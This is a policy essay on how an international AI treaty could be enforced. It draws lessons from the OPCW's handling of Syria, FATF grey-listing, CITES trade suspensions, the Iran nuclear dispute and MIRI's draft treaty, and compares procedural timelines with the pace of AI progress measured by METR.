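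The secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team. Its first report, published in April (OPCW, 2020), covers three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team concluded that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in two of the attacks and that a helicopter had dropped a cylinder of chlorine on the hospital in the third. Syria refused to let the team in, so the team relied on witnesses, samples, remains of the weapons and information from other governments.

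The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", which means it must have enough reliable information for "an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe" that somebody was involved. The team compares this with the standard that the International Criminal Court uses to issue an arrest warrant, which is well below what a court needs to convict. The team reports the facts to the council and the conference, which draw the legal conclusions. It has no authority to declare a breach of the convention.

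The council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks and its remaining weapons, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the council and hold office (OPCW, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons*, 2021). It was the first suspension since the organisation began work in 1997, according to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021). The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. This decision, too, would have fallen short of two thirds if abstentions had counted.

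The suspension did not change the government's behaviour. By November 2023 Syria had still completed none of the three measures (OPCW, 2023). Rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities opened sites and archives. In its fifth report, the first with Syrian cooperation, the team applied the same standard of proof and attributed a 2016 chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita to the former government's air force (OPCW, 2026). In June 2026 Syria added facilities, weapons and storage sites to its declaration, which confirmed the secretariat's long-standing view that the original was incomplete.

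The council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. The 2021 decision required Syria to complete all three measures first, but 19 of the secretariat's 26 outstanding issues remained open, as Abdulghany points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. The conference had bypassed its own condition in November 2025 by letting the council decide on the basis of progress. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) says this sets no precedent.

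Waiting until all 26 issues were resolved to restore Syria's voting rights would have punished a cooperative government for its predecessor's secrecy. Inspectors were also finding weapons, including dozens of chemical bombs and rockets whose discovery was announced in May, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). But the next suspended state will know that the conditions for regaining its rights are negotiable. An AI treaty could restore rights in stages, for example by letting a state vote again once inspectors have full access and hold office once its declaration is complete.

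An AI treaty should also include the power to name a culprit from the start. Adding that power later took a two-thirds vote against the wishes of three large countries, and an AI agreement may have too few members to outvote even one of them. "Reasonable grounds" seems a high enough standard of proof for demanding logs or suspending a party's voting rights, but a penalty that could ruin a company should require stronger proof.

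### Why states break treaties

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign, because they negotiate the terms, usually in their own interest, and then build ministries and routines around them. They attributed most breaches to unclear wording, a lack of the money or skills needed to comply, or social and economic change that takes longer than the treaty allows. They therefore favoured regular reporting, clearer rules, technical help and persistent questioning. They thought sanctions were too burdensome, and attracted too little support, for routine use.

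Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, the critics who noted that states often promise only what they would have done anyway, replied that a treaty's depth matters. By depth they meant how far it makes states depart from that course. A deeper treaty brings greater benefits but also makes cheating more profitable, so it needs stronger enforcement. A simple version of their argument is that a state gains nothing by cheating if

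chance of being caught and punished × cost of the punishment > gain from cheating

Suppose the chance of catching a cheat is 50%. If cheating on a shallow treaty is worth $1 billion, a punishment costing more than $2 billion will deter it. If cheating on a deep treaty is worth $20 billion, the punishment must cost more than $40 billion. Better inspections that raise the chance to 80% would lower that threshold to $25 billion, but inspections won't deter cheating if nobody punishes it.

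The cases support each side about equally. Greece lacked a proper counting system and fixed it within months, much as Chayes and Chayes would expect. Canada had enough money and skilled officials but did not want to pay. Assad's government was concealing weapons it meant to use. Russia's case supports both sides, because it could not afford to comply without help, but the help came with conditions and export limits. The Chinese CFC-11 case is harder to place because outsiders do not know how much officials knew.

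Downs and colleagues probably better explain how the United States and China would behave under a treaty with strict limits. Both countries have the engineers and money to supervise their developers, and a secret lead in AI could be worth far more than $20 billion to either. MIRI's draft would be one of the deepest treaties ever written, because it would make both governments stop work that their companies are racing to do. Chayes and Chayes would be a better guide to an agreement that only required developers to report large training runs and accept audits. The rules would be new, officials would disagree about what counts towards training compute, and a regulator might miss a breach because nobody on its staff could read the logs.

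### What help could mean for AI

Chayes and Chayes would start by making the rules clear. A developer unsure whether to count reinforcement learning could ask the treaty's secretariat before training began and get a published answer within, say, two weeks. This would take little effort, and a developer that ignored the answer could no longer claim to have misunderstood the rules.

Most countries also need people who can evaluate a frontier model. Governments with AI safety institutes could lend staff to a regulator for six months, as governments lend auditors to ICAO. The visitors could help the regulator repeat a developer's safety tests and train its permanent staff. They should come from countries without a competing developer, since the work would expose them to commercial secrets.

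Access to computing power is a riskier form of help. A regulator needs chips to run evaluations, but a state in breach could use them to train another forbidden model. The treaty body could instead run its own data centre, give regulators time on it for approved tests, and log every job. Sharing safety research carries a similar but smaller risk. Methods for monitoring agents are fairly safe to share, but research that makes a model more reliable may also make it more powerful.

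Existing treaties also reward membership. Wasil and colleagues note that the OPCW supports peaceful chemistry and the IAEA peaceful nuclear energy, and suggest that an AI agreement could share safe and useful applications. Sharing these might persuade a country without a frontier developer to join and stay honest, because it would lose the benefits if it hid a data centre for someone else.

Aid would hardly sway the two leading countries, because no plausible aid budget could compete with the cost of a large AI cluster. At 2025 prices, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips costs roughly $3 billion, more than three times what the Multilateral Fund had for the whole world over its best-funded three years.

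A government that reports its own developer's breach should get better terms than one that waits for inspectors to find it. Suppose Country A discovers that a company concealed two thirds of its training compute. Country A could report the company, secure the model's weights so that no one can use them, and accept a plan with deadlines for adding inspectors, metering compute and fully checking past declarations. The treaty body could supply the staff that the regulator lacked. But if Country A's officials approved the training run and then helped to hide it, extra staff would not solve the problem, and the council should go straight to penalties.

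## Penalties: lost rights, markets, chips and the use of force

The mildest penalties for breaking a treaty take away rights inside the organisation, such as a vote or a seat on the council. Harsher ones withhold aid, list the country publicly as deficient, or restrict its trade. The UN Security Council can order sanctions that every state must apply, and the last resort is armed force. A treaty body can usually impose only the mildest penalties itself, because the others depend on banks, customs officers and armies that it doesn't control.

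Suspending a state's vote works best when the state can easily do what is required to regain it. A UN member that falls two years behind on its dues normally loses its vote in the General Assembly. Iran lost its vote in January 2022 and regained it within weeks, after South Korea paid about $18 million from Iranian funds it had frozen. Syria's government would have had to give up hidden weapons to regain its OPCW vote, and it never gave them up.

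### When a breach does not pay

By the deterrence condition that follows from Downs and colleagues' argument, the smallest loss that will deter a breach is:

required loss = gain ÷ chance of detection and response

Suppose a secret training run is worth 100 units to a government, and there is a 30% chance that others detect it and respond. To deter the run, the penalty must impose a loss greater than 100 ÷ 0.3, or about 333 units. The 30% might combine a 60% chance that inspectors find the run with a 50% chance that the council acts on their report. Halving either chance would double the required loss, so a hesitant council weakens deterrence as much as poor inspection does.

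A delayed penalty must be larger to deter a government, because governments care less about losses that fall years later, perhaps on their successors. If a government discounts the future at 20% a year and the penalty arrives after three years, the loss must be 1.2³, or about 1.73, times as large as an immediate one.

With AI, the gain may also grow while other countries deliberate, since a developer could use the forbidden model to build a better one. If the gain doubles every year, it will reach 800 by the time the penalty arrives. A lead in AI might also make the government harder to punish, for instance by improving its cyber defences.

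| Situation | Gain | Chance of detection and response | Required loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt penalty | 100 | 30% | 333 |
| Penalty three years late | 100 | 30% | 576 |
| Gain doubles yearly for three years | 800 | 30% | 2,667 |
| Same, and the lead makes a response less likely | 800 | 10% | 8,000 |
| Prompt penalty that also removes the model | 100 | 30% | 233 |

In the last row, the government keeps its gain only in the 70% of cases where nobody responds, so the required loss is 0.7 × 100 ÷ 0.3. Removing the model early also stops the gain from growing.

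Other countries can impose only limited penalties, and a trade ban hurts them too. If the largest loss they are willing to inflict is 500, a government that gains 800 by cheating still benefits, even if detection is certain. The formula also assumes that the government compares its options calmly. A government that expects its rival to cheat next month may cheat despite almost any penalty.

### How a list becomes a cost

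The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. It has about 40 members, no founding treaty and no power to fine anyone. Its main penalty is to put a country on one of two lists.

Assessors from other governments evaluate a country's laws and how well they work in practice. A country with poor results gets time to improve, usually a year. If it makes too little progress, a regional group drafts an action plan with it, as the Financial Intelligence Authority's *How the FATF lists and de-lists countries* (2025) explains. The government makes a high-level political commitment to the plan, and the country goes on the "grey list". The country then reports regularly until it has completed the plan. Assessors visit to check that the reforms are real and likely to last, and FATF's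 members decide by consensus whether to remove the country from the list.

Côte d'Ivoire went on the grey list on 25 October 2024. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), FATF judged in June 2026 that the country had substantially completed its plan, which included better supervision of banks and more prosecutions, and removed it from the list on 30 October after a visit. Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left the same day, and about 20 countries and territories remained.

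The "black list" is for the most serious cases, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks all countries to apply extra checks to dealings with these countries and, in the worst cases, countermeasures (*High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*). Only Iran and North Korea face countermeasures, according to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

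These lists impose costs on countries through banks. A bank in Abidjan that wants to make dollar payments needs an account with a larger bank, often in New York. The larger bank has to assess the account's risk, which depends partly on the foreign bank's home country. Grey-listing does not require the larger bank to investigate every customer from that country, and FATF (2023) opposed cutting off whole classes of customers. But a bank that earns little from an account and fears a large fine may ask for more documents, charge more or close the account.

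In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) compared 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017 and found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, so Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to select the economic and political factors that best predicted listing or capital flows, then estimated the effect of listing with those factors held constant.

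The method cannot adjust for something nobody measured, such as a banking scandal that alarmed both investors and FATF. An earlier study by Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro found no general fall in cross-border bank flows after listing. The 7.6% is therefore best read as evidence that the cost can be large, but any one country could lose much less.

Most listed countries reform. By October 2024 FATF had reviewed 137 countries and territories and publicly identified 112, of which 85 (76%) had made the necessary reforms and left the process, according to SAMIFIN's *"Black and grey" lists*. Some would have reformed anyway, however, and countries can pass laws more easily than they can convict money launderers.

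Critics consider the system unfair to poor countries, which have the fewest trained investigators and often the weakest ties to foreign banks. FATF's president said in October that 84% of the results assessed in the least developed countries showed low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. When banks withdraw, migrants' families and charities suffer along with criminals. Most listed countries also have no seat of their own on the body that judges them.

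Rich members seem to get gentler treatment. In 2016 FATF gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies but never grey-listed it. Turkey and South Africa were both grey-listed despite being members. FATF has also relaxed its rules for the least developed countries and promised them more support. Its new evaluation of the United States is due this month.

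### Wildlife trade and forced labour

The Standing Committee of the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), a 1973 treaty with 185 parties, can recommend that all parties suspend trade with a country in some or all listed species. It can do so if the country has inadequate laws, fails to report for three years in a row or lets traders take too many of a species. The convention does not mention this penalty. Each party imposes it under its general right to adopt stricter domestic rules.

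On 27 March 2023 a CITES notice recommended that parties suspend commercial trade with Mexico in every listed species, because Mexico had submitted a weak plan against illegal fishing for the totoaba. Poachers catch this large fish in nets that also drown the vaquita, the world's rarest porpoise. Since the suspension covered all listed species, it also affected exporters of crocodile leather and timber who had nothing to do with the fishing. It lasted 17 days and ended after Mexico submitted a better plan.

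This happened quickly because the committee asked for a document. Catching poachers takes longer, and only about ten vaquitas are left. Trade suspensions also work better against exporters than importers, so they fall mostly on developing countries, though Italy faced one in 1992. CITES sensibly lets parties trade with non-members only if those countries supply comparable permits. An AI agreement could copy this rule so that countries would gain nothing by staying out.

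The ILO has no trade of its own to suspend, but if a government ignores the recommendations of a commission of inquiry, Article 33 of the ILO constitution allows its annual conference to take any action it considers "wise and expedient". The ILO has done this only three times since 1919, against Myanmar in 2000, Belarus in 2023 and Myanmar again in 2025.

In 1998 an ILO commission found that Myanmar's military government was using forced labour on a wide scale, for instance to carry army supplies and build roads. In 2000 the ILO's conference asked governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with the country so that they did not support the practice. The request required no specific action, and most companies continued their dealings. But the government admitted an ILO liaison officer in 2002 and agreed in 2007 to let victims complain without punishment. The United States banned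 imports from Myanmar in 2003. The ILO lifted its measures in 2012 and 2013, after a partly civilian government had begun reforms.

The ILO gave other governments a reason to act and kept someone in the country to receive complaints, but Western sanctions and Myanmar's own politics probably did more to bring about the reforms. The army seized power again in 2021. The ILO's 2025 resolution was more specific and urged members to cut off supplies such as jet fuel. By then Myanmar had been under Western sanctions for four years and on FATF's black list since 2022, so its government had less to lose from further penalties.

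### Iran: sanctions, bombing and the loss of access

The IAEA's board found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025 because it had failed for years to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The agency's statute requires the board to report such a finding to the Security Council, but the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) left the timing of the report to be decided later. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site, according to DW.

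Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency believes more than 200 kg of it remains at one site.

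UN sanctions returned that September through an unusual procedure called snapback. Under a 2015 deal, Iran had accepted tight nuclear limits in return for relief from UN sanctions. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. If one of the remaining participants reported a serious breach, the Security Council had 30 days to vote to continue the relief. Otherwise, the old sanctions came back automatically (UN News, 2025).

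This reversed the effect of the veto, because Russia and China could not block sanctions by voting against them. Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August. On 19 September only four of the 15 members voted to continue the sanctions relief, according to the UN record, and the sanctions took effect on 28 September. Russia and China deny that the three countries had the right to use the procedure, which leaves a large gap in enforcement.

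In Cairo on 9 September, Iran had agreed with the IAEA on procedures for restarting inspections. It said it would suspend the arrangement when sanctions returned (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*), and formally cancelled it after a further board resolution in November (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). How much access inspectors lost because of these penalties is hard to know, because the Europeans had complained that the Cairo arrangement set no dates for visiting the bombed sites.

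On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, saying they aimed to change the regime and hit its nuclear and missile programmes. The United States claimed self-defence, and Iran called the attack a breach of the UN Charter (House of Commons Library, *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026*, 2026). A conditional ceasefire began on 8 April, but fighting later resumed (House of Commons Library, *Iran in 2026*, 2026).

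The IAEA's board repeatedly postponed referring Iran to the UN in New York. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) lists each postponement and presents them as chances for Iran to change course. In June 2026 the board again called on Iran to comply, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). On 9 September it voted for the referral by 23 votes to 3 (Russia, China and Niger), with 8 abstentions.

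In response to a 2006 referral, the Security Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). New measures are unlikely this time because they need nine votes and no veto, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), and because the earlier sanctions are already back in force.

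In the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The IAEA took a softer line in a report, suggesting "incremental steps" towards normal inspections, according to Arab News.

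Iran argues that information from inspections could guide further attacks. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, added on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand access to sites under threat while refusing to condemn the strikes on them (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). The Western reply is that no technical or safety problem keeps inspectors out and that Iran cannot suspend its inspection agreement under any circumstances (Farrey, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

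The Western governments are right about the legal duty, and Iran was obstructing inspectors long before anyone bombed it. But their reply about inspectors' safety doesn't address Iran's objection about who might use what the inspectors find. The exact location of the remaining uranium would be valuable to an attacker, and two of the countries that most want it found have already attacked Iran twice. Even if Iran is using the argument as an excuse, another government could make it sincerely.

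The same problem would arise in AI if countries that learned a data centre's location from inspectors were prepared to bomb it. To reduce this risk, countries could promise not to attack sites that are open to inspection. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, through several military crises.

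### Penalties for developers and for states

An AI developer's national authority would impose the penalties. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $40 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $1.2 billion. At a 30% chance of detection and punishment, the expected cost would be $360 million. That would deter careless record-keeping, but not a secret training run that the company expected to put it ahead of all its competitors.

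Suspending the company's licence to train large models would hurt it more. A leading developer could lose its position after six months without a new model, and the authority could impose the suspension while it was still investigating. It could also order the company to delete the model. The US Federal Trade Commission did something similar in 2021, when it made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models built with users' photos. Inspectors would have trouble confirming that no copy survived, so the order would need heavy personal penalties for anyone who kept one.

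Some researchers want to build the penalty into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) distinguishes enforcement that prevents a breach, as when an employer withholds tax from wages, from enforcement that follows one, such as fines and the seizure of illegal chips. One preventive method it discusses is offline licensing, in which a chip would stop working after a set amount of use unless its owner got a new licence. Refusing the licence would take effect within weeks, which avoids most of the delay shown in the table of required losses. But the hardware is not ready, and whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's data centres, a power that neither the United States nor China would leave to the other.

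States could lose access to chips, cloud services and markets, but these penalties work at different speeds. Providers can cut off cloud customers in a day, but a country that rents its computing power abroad is unlikely to be the most dangerous. A chip embargo leaves existing chips running. Until its chips wore out, a state with 100,000 H100s could repeat the 90-day run in the earlier example four times a year, for a total of about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. Denying spare parts and service for chip-making machines would take even longer to have an effect, though the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced ones.

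An AI agreement could also copy FATF, with chip makers and cloud companies in place of banks. A treaty body would evaluate each national authority and list countries whose authorities failed to carry out an action plan. The companies would then check buyers from grey-listed countries more closely and refuse buyers from black-listed ones. Such a list would be quicker to set up than a full system for certifying jurisdictions. To avoid repeating FATF's faults, it would need an appeal procedure and help for poor countries.

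| Penalty | Record | Version for AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of votes | Iran paid its dues; Syria kept its weapons | Suspend a party's vote in the council | Costs a determined cheat little |
| Public listing | 85 of FATF's 112 listed countries reformed and left | Sellers of chips and cloud services check or refuse buyers | Falls hardest on weak states |
| Trade suspension | Mexico produced a new plan in 17 days | Embargo on chips and chip-making machines | Existing chips keep working |
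| UN sanctions | Returned against Iran without restoring access | All states must cut off supplies | Veto |
| Armed force | Wrecked Iran's plants; inspectors lost track of the uranium | Sabotage or strikes on data centres | Legality and escalation |

### Penalising the United States or China

Both leading AI countries can veto Security Council sanctions against themselves. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. Nicaragua asked the Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

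Snapback shows how to design a penalty that a veto can't block. An AI agreement could state in advance that certain embargoes begin 30 days after a formal finding of breach unless the council votes to stop them. Trager and colleagues' automatic trade bans use the same idea. The permanent members accepted snapback against Iran, but they would be much more reluctant to accept it against themselves. Governments would also still have to enforce the embargo, and some would refuse, as Russia and China have over Iran.

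Middle-sized powers have some leverage over the United States. The EU can fine American developers or bar their models from its market. American companies also depend on Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory chips. However, Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, so neither seems likely to join an embargo against it.

China and the United States can hurt each other more directly. In April 2025 China restricted exports of several rare earth metals in response to American tariffs. Shortages of the magnets made from them soon disrupted car production, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week. The United States had its own controls on chips and software. That autumn the two governments agreed to suspend some of their measures. Either country could use similar restrictions to punish a breach of an AI agreement without needing a vote,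 but it could just as easily use them in an unrelated dispute.

The simplest penalty for a violation is for the other side to stop complying too. Under the general law of treaties, a serious breach of a two-party treaty allows the other party to suspend or end it. Each government would know that if it cheated and got caught, its rival would resume training too. This threat is credible as long as the rival wants to resume, but it is much weaker if both governments believe superintelligence would kill everyone, because resuming would add to the danger.

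In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. When the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, for instance, it already had a substitute in its thousands of nuclear weapons. The NPT let five powers keep their nuclear weapons while others promised not to acquire any. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this kind of arrangement, combined with rules on how states use the technology, the only multilateral option with a strong precedent for powerful military technologies.

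For the deterrence condition, the finding means that both governments will see a very large gain from cheating, since nothing else would replace what they gave up. Supporters of a halt would answer that the older cases don't apply, because a weapon likely to kill its owner isn't worth having. Only governments that already accept the danger find that answer persuasive. A threshold for reporting and auditing requires much less of governments, so weaker penalties could support it.

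### Sabotage and air strikes in MIRI's draft

Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, allows the use of force. If credible evidence shows that a country is building superintelligence or is about to, any party may take "protective actions" against it, even if that country never joined the treaty. These include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military attacks on data centres.

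Force is meant as a last resort. Unless time is short, governments should first try sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. An attacker must limit harm to civilians and explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. It may not use the danger as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows these rules. A separate article sets up a process for resolving disputes, to reduce the number of unnecessary attacks.

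MIRI's justification for using force is that a single superintelligence, built by anyone, would be as dangerous as a mass exchange of nuclear weapons, so punishment afterwards would be useless. Force could stop the project before it finished. Writing the threat into a treaty might also prevent a war by miscalculation, because every government would know beforehand which projects others would attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival powers would probably sabotage a bid for AI dominance with or without a treaty.

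The UN Charter forbids the use of force except with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" (Article 51). Some governments claim a right to act earlier when an attack is imminent, but a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, saying that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. Parties to a treaty could perhaps consent in advance to certain actions on their own territory, but they cannot consent for a country that stayed out, and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

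One of the draft's definitions makes this worse by presuming that any AI development that exceeds the treaty's limits without permission aims at superintelligence. A country that repeated the training of DeepSeek-R1 would fall under this presumption, although that model is nearly two years old and has not caused any destruction. Accusers would not have to prove intent, which is reasonable for starting an inspection, but starting a war should require far more. Any use of force should at least require a council vote and evidence that a specific project is dangerous. The draft does not include approving attacks among the council's tasks.

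The other danger is escalation. The target might not believe the attack is limited, particularly if its military uses the same data centre, and it might have nuclear weapons. An attacker could also be wrong about the facts, since even a careful audit of a large cluster leaves some chip-hours unexplained.

Iran's experience partly supports both sides. Bombing set back uranium enrichment more in days than resolutions had in years. But a second war followed within nine months of the first attacks, and inspectors now know less about the remaining uranium than they did before the bombing. Most countries would find chips harder to replace than centrifuges, so a strike on a data centre might delay an AI project for longer. The strike would not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere or the engineers' knowledge.

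Most governments would be very reluctant to bomb a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia. Article XII would be much easier to use against a small country without nuclear weapons, but the two states most able to build superintelligence, the United States and China, both have them.

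## How long the procedures take: one suspected breach from first doubt to penalty

A penalty comes only after questions, inspections and votes, and a developer may finish training before these are over. Suppose Country B has satellite images and electricity data suggesting that a developer in Country A is using 100,000 chips for a training run that nobody declared. The run will last 90 days. Assume also that Country B raises its doubts on the day the run begins, which would take unusual luck but gives the procedures the most time. Anyone who wants to interrupt the training has until day 90, when the developer will have a finished model that it can copy.

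### Three timetables

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, Country B can send its question through the OPCW's council, which must pass it on within 24 hours. Country A has ten days to answer, and the council has another 24 hours to forward the reply, so Country B receives it by day 12. Country B can then ask for more information, but this follow-up has no deadline. If the doubt remains after 60 days, Country B can request a special session of all the parties. A third of them must support the request, and the session must open within 30 days, by day 90.

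Country B can skip the 60 days if it thinks the matter is urgent. The session would then open by about day 30, but the parties could hardly impose a penalty at that session, because they can suspend a state's rights only once it has failed to do what the council asked by a set date. The council gave Syria 90 days, as long as this whole training run, and Syria lost its voting rights more than nine months after the council set that deadline.

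A challenge inspection is much faster. Country B can request one without asking questions first, though China, Iran and Russia would dispute that. If the team lands as soon as the rules allow and the host uses every permitted delay, inspectors enter on day 5 and finish by about day 9. Under the inspection annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectors must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to headquarters, by around day 13. Country A gets a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection so it can point out secrets, and the final version is due ten days later, around day 39. The council must then review the report but has no deadline for a decision.

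MIRI's team started from these rules and shortened the time limits. Article XI of its draft treaty, on the If Anyone Builds It website, lets any party raise a concern about a possible breach, an ambiguous situation or the misuse of force under the treaty. That party notifies the accused state, the head of the secretariat and the council together. The accused state must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The team halved the convention's ten days because digital developments spread so quickly, and it thinks even five may be too long.

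If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, Country B can take it to the council. The council may have staff collect documents, hold closed technical meetings or send inspectors. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, restrict the state's AI work or make the state give up chips. It can also call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

Elsewhere in the draft, the council has 24 hours to seek consensus before it votes, and the host has another 24 hours to let inspectors in. Inspectors could therefore enter on day 7, or on day 2 if Country B asked for them at the start. But the draft sets no deadline for the inspectors' report or the council's ruling. Article XI also does not stop Country A from voting on its own case if it has a seat. The annotators hope that rulings will come quickly enough for governments to wait for them before using force. A deadline for the ruling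 would make that more likely.

Real disputes can take far longer. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025 and voted 454 days later, on 9 September 2026, to refer it to the Security Council. The Straits Times reports that inspectors had already spent years on the case. Arab News reports that they were still shut out of the main sites two months after the referral.

Two wars and several postponements make this case unusual, but the previous Iranian case was also slow, even though nobody bombed Iran between the finding and the first sanctions. The board found Iran in breach on 24 September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council 133 days later. The council imposed its first sanctions on 23 December 2006, also about 15 months after the finding.

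| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Article XI of MIRI's draft | Iran, counted from the 2025 finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | No separate deadline | 36 hours | Not applicable |
| Explanation due | Day 10 if asked directly; day 12 through the council | Day 5 | Inspectors had been asking for years |
| Inspectors enter | Day 5, if requested at once | About day 7; day 2 if requested at once | Still shut out of the main sites after day 454 |
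| Inspectors report | About day 13; final version about day 39 | No deadline | Not applicable |
| Political decision | Special session can be sought from day 60, or earlier if urgent | Council can take over from day 5; no deadline for a ruling | Referral on day 454 |
| Does the 90-day run finish first? | Not before the inspection, but almost certainly before a penalty | Only if the council takes more than 12 weeks | Yes, by 364 days |

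If Country B noticed the run on its 30th day, a challenge inspection would still fit into the remaining 60 days. Country B would gain the ordinary right to request a special session on the day the training ended. Even MIRI's 36 hours is slow, since a cluster of this size would pass the draft's upper limit in seven hours.

### What a delay costs

While a council deliberates, the rest of the field moves on. METR tracks that progress with a measure called the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff estimate how long a skilled person needs for each of many tasks, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling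 time at about 3.6 months, so over a delay of *t* months

growth in time horizon = 2^(*t*/3.6)

The last column of the table below uses a slower doubling time of seven months, the upper end of the long-run trend that METR (2026) gave in January.

| Delay | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1.03 times | 1.02 times |
| 60 days | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
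| 90 days | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 15 months | 18 times | 4.4 times |

The choice of trend matters more than errors in the data. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the estimates of human task times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change either way would put the 15-month figure between about 14 and 25. The horizons of individual models were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3.

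An 18-fold longer horizon doesn't mean a model is 18 times as capable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The tasks are also mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, where a computer can check the answer. In January METR reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve reading a screen. Its November update added work that needs judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

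Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and relies partly on data from inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed an estimated 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March. By October they completed 46% of those tasks and 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could complete at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. METR's trend would predict almost a fourfold increase, which these figures neither confirm nor rule out. Even one doubling in seven months is fast compared with a dispute that lasts 15 months.

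Progress could also speed up, as METR found at Anthropic, in which case a fixed doubling time would understate the harm from delay. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, who sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very many people or overthrow the government. The article adds that even most people who worry about such risks expect them to be years away.

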